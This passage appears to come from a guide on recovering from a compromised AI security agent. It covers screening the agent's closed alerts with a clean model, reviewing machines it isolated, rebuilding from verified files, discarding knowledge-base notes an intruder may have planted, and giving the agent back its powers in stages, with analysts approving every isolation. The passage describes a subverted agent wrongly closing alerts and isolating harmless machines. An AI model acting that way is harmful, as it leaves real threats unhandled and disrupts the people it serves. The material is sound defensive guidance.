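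If the last known good time was ten days ago, about 3,000 closed alerts are in doubt, and reading them all would take 250 hours. A clean model from another provider can screen them first. If it flags 10% for review, analysts have 300 alerts to read, which takes 25 hours. They should also read all the closed alerts about protected machines and a random sample of the rest. The team must also check the computers that the agent isolated during this period, since some may have been harmless.

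5. **Restore from verified versions.** Engineers should first find and fix the cause, or the same attack may work again. Hugging Face closed the flaw that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials involved, then began replacing others as a precaution. The company should likewise build a new server from files whose hashes match its approved records and issue new credentials. It should restore the knowledge base from a copy made before the last known good time, because notes that the agent or an intruder added later could mislead the new installation.

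The restored agent then goes through the replay and runs alongside the fallback before it closes any alerts. The last power it regains is isolating computers, and for the first few weeks an analyst should approve every isolation it requests.
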